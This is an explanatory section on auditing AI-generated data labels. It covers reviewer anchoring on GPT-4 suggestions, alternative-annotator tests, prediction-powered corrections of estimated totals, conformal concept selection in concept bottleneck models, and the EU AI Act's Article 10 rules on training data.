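An audit could show reviewers the AI's label and ask whether it is right. Schroeder and colleagues tested how this affects the answers in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers labeled 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

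Crowd workers labeling without help chose 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. Other workers, who saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them. Workers who were told that the suggestions came from an AI still adopted most of them. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who saw its suggestions as text, although its own labels were the same. The number of quotes labeled with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

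The suggestions also made the workers agree more often. All five chose a suggested theme 8 percent of the time without suggestions and up to 38 percent with them. This agreement came partly from the shared suggestions, though auditors often treat agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality. Workers also took longer with suggestions, between 66 and 91 seconds per quote compared with 54 without them, partly because they had to rate the suggestions too.

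Some of the change may have been an improvement. The themes are open to interpretation, and a suggestion can remind someone of a theme they overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) gives an example from a project that labels what a sentence reveals about its speaker. A language model identified that someone who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is probably vegetarian, which human annotators had missed. But if reviewers see the AI's answer first, an auditor can't tell which of their changes are corrections and which are errors they adopted.

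People also accept wrong suggestions when the answer is a matter of fact. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check suggested values for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables in the companies' reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a value as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values than the others. People skeptical of AI found more of the errors, while a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. An audit form that requires an explanation only when reviewers reject a label would probably make the labeler look better than it is.

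In the *WhoSaidIt* project, annotators see the model's answer only after they have given their own. An auditor can use these first answers to compute error rates, then let people reconsider the cases where they and the AI disagree. This review can correct human slips, but it won't catch mistakes that the person and the AI share, because it covers only disagreements.

### Testing whether an AI can stand in for an annotator

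Human annotators make mistakes too, so an auditor needs to know what error rate is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, answer this by comparing the AI with individual people. Their test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items in most cases. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the AI or the absent annotator agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
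3. The AI beats this annotator if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the lower price of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose the AI and an expert tie on 80 of 100 images, the AI does better on 8 and the expert does better on 12. Ties count for both, so the AI's share is 0.88 and the expert's is 0.92. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI clearly beats the expert, although it did slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.1, the difference is no longer significant and the AI fails. The result therefore depends on how much worse than the expert the auditor will let the AI be in exchange for cheaper labels.

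On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some prompt. But the results varied between concepts within the same dataset. For photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features of color, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on features of shape, such as asymmetry or an irregular border. A doctor who relied on a CBM trained on these labels would need to know about this difference, which a single result for the whole dataset would not show.

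The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and compares how well the two sets of three agree. On its scale, perfect agreement is 1 and chance is 0. The AI passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than about a tenth. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, the AI passes if agreement stays at or above about 0.56 after the replacement.

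Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason first, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. They passed in 95 when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, but this figure is somewhat generous because trying several prompts on the same items gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

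One image dataset came with known correct answers, which can be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A labeler can pass the test of Calderon and colleagues and still make systematic errors. Suppose three people label the 10,000 texts from the hostility example, and each makes random errors on 10 percent of them. Labeler B is wrong on only 8 percent, so it would usually pass, even though it marks every harmless dialect text as hostile. Running the test on dialect texts alone would expose the problem. Omar and colleagues recommend a similar version of the test for each group when an AI should represent all of them, because an AI that follows the majority can pass overall while misrepresenting a minority.

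This kind of test cannot detect errors that the human annotators share with the AI. If most annotators also heard hostility in the dialect, B would look even better. The result also means little when the annotators hardly agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an AI that answered at random sometimes passed once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

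### Correcting a total

Human labels can also correct figures computed from AI labels. Suppose the AI marks 18 percent of 10,000 texts as hostile. People independently label a random 500 of the 10,000, and the AI marks 8 percentage points more of that sample as hostile than they do. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 texts is 18 − 8 = 10 percent.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 500 checked texts. If the AI made 40 false alarms there and missed nothing, as Labeler B would on average, the 95 percent margin is

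1.96 × √((0.08 − 0.08²) / 500) = 0.024

so the corrected share is 10 percent, give or take 2.4 points. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that such intervals are valid without any assumption about the model that supplies the predictions. A better model only makes them narrower.

The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of 2.6 points, so the AI's 10,000 labels have added very little. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more flexible form of the estimator, which uses a number λ to control how much weight the AI's labels get:

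corrected share = λ × (AI's share in the unchecked texts) + average of (human label − λ × AI label) in the checked texts

For any fixed λ, the result is right on average even if the AI is biased, because the second term removes any bias the first term adds. With λ = 0 the formula doesn't use the AI's labels, and with λ = 1 it gives the simple correction. In this example, the best λ is about 0.56, which lowers the margin to about 1.8 points. The 500 human labels then give the same margin as about 1,000 would without the AI.

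Design-based supervised learning reaches a similar correction through the probability π that the auditor selects a given text for human labeling. Each checked text gets the value

AI label + (human label − AI label) / π

and each unchecked text keeps its AI label. Here π is 500/10,000, or 0.05, so every error in the sample counts 20 times. The AI marked 1,800 texts as hostile, and the 40 false alarms subtract 800, which leaves 1,000, or 10 percent again.

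Because the formula includes π, the auditor can check some texts more often than others without biasing the total. If people check 250 of the texts marked hostile and 250 of the unmarked ones, the margin from false alarms falls to about 1.1 points. But even if they find no hostile texts among the 250 unmarked ones, there could still be about 100 among the unmarked texts they didn't check. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites a stratified version of prediction-powered inference by Fisch and colleagues (2024).

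*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) reports tests of design-based supervised learning on 18 classification tasks with labels from language models. The corrected estimates had little bias, and their confidence intervals were about as reliable as intended. However, the method depends on accurate human labels and isn't meant for classifying individual documents. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, it was one of the two corrections that made studies miss more real differences.

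These methods correct the estimate without changing the student. After the correction, the developer knows that about 10 percent of the texts are hostile, but a student trained on B's labels still marks 18 percent as hostile, including every harmless text in the dialect. Fixing the student requires better labels and retraining. The audit sample can help if someone examines the errors as well as counting them. All 40 false alarms are in one dialect, so people could relabel the texts in that dialect first.

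### Labels with a statistical guarantee

Some methods try to build a safeguard into the labeling. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) describes one called ULCBM. Like VLG-CBM, it takes concepts from GPT-3 and uses Grounding DINO to look for them in photographs of the matching class. It then keeps the concepts that the detector reports with a confidence of at least 1 − λ, where λ is now a setting for the whole dataset.

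To choose λ, Li and Huai set aside 20 percent of the training images for calibration. They measure three losses on these images, each of which depends on the set of concepts kept for an image:

- Discriminability compares how well the kept concepts match the image with how well the concepts of all other classes match it.
- Coverage measures how closely the kept concepts represent the full list for the image's class.
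- Diversity penalizes a set that contains little of the variety in that list.

For each loss, they pick a limit α and look for the smallest λ at which the average loss on the N calibration images is at most

α − (1 − α)/N

They then use the largest of the three λ values. The small subtraction allows for chance in the calibration sample. A theorem guarantees that the expected loss on a new image is then at most α, if the image comes from the same source as the calibration images. In tests on three image collections, ULCBM met all three limits. It identified 75.5 percent of the birds in CUB, compared with 74.4 percent for VLG-CBM.

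The guarantee doesn't cover whether a concept is present in an image. The calibration uses the images' class labels and similarity scores from an image and text encoder, but no human concept labels. Adding a concept can never increase any of the three losses, even if the detector was wrong about it. If a bird has dark eyes and the detector reports yellow ones, keeping "yellow eyes" makes it slightly easier to stay within the limits on these losses. Li and Huai show an image for which their method removed this mistake, but only low detector confidence can cause the removal, so confident mistakes remain.

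The same mathematics could provide a more useful guarantee with different calibration data. If people labeled the concepts in the calibration images, the loss could be the share of present concepts that the labeler misses, which also never increases as the threshold drops. The developer could then guarantee, for example, that the labeler misses at most 10 percent of the concepts in an image on average. The labeler could still miss far more in one group of images, and the guarantee would hold only relative to those people's labels.

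### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the EU AI Act's current rules for the training, validation and test data of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must prepare the data using appropriate practices, and the rules explicitly cover annotation and labeling. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure, look for gaps, and check for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must suit the system's purpose, represent the people it will be used on well enough, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible.

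Article 10 doesn't distinguish between human and AI labelers, set an error rate or sample size, or mention human reference labels. Its rules on bias fit closely with measuring error rates by group, and the duty to state what the data measure could cover the definition of each concept. Providers must also keep technical documentation, which includes the procedures for labeling and cleaning the data, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Whether they must also search for missed labels or use an unrelated judge depends on what counts as appropriate.

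None of these data rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A CBM that grades knee x-rays would probably count as part of a medical device and fall under the 2028 date. A general-purpose language model like Steerling-8B isn't high-risk in itself, though a hiring tool built on it could be.

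Measuring error rates by group can require data on people's ethnicity, health or religion, which European law protects. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. Providers have to restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. For other AI systems, the article permits these checks under the same safeguards but doesn't require them.
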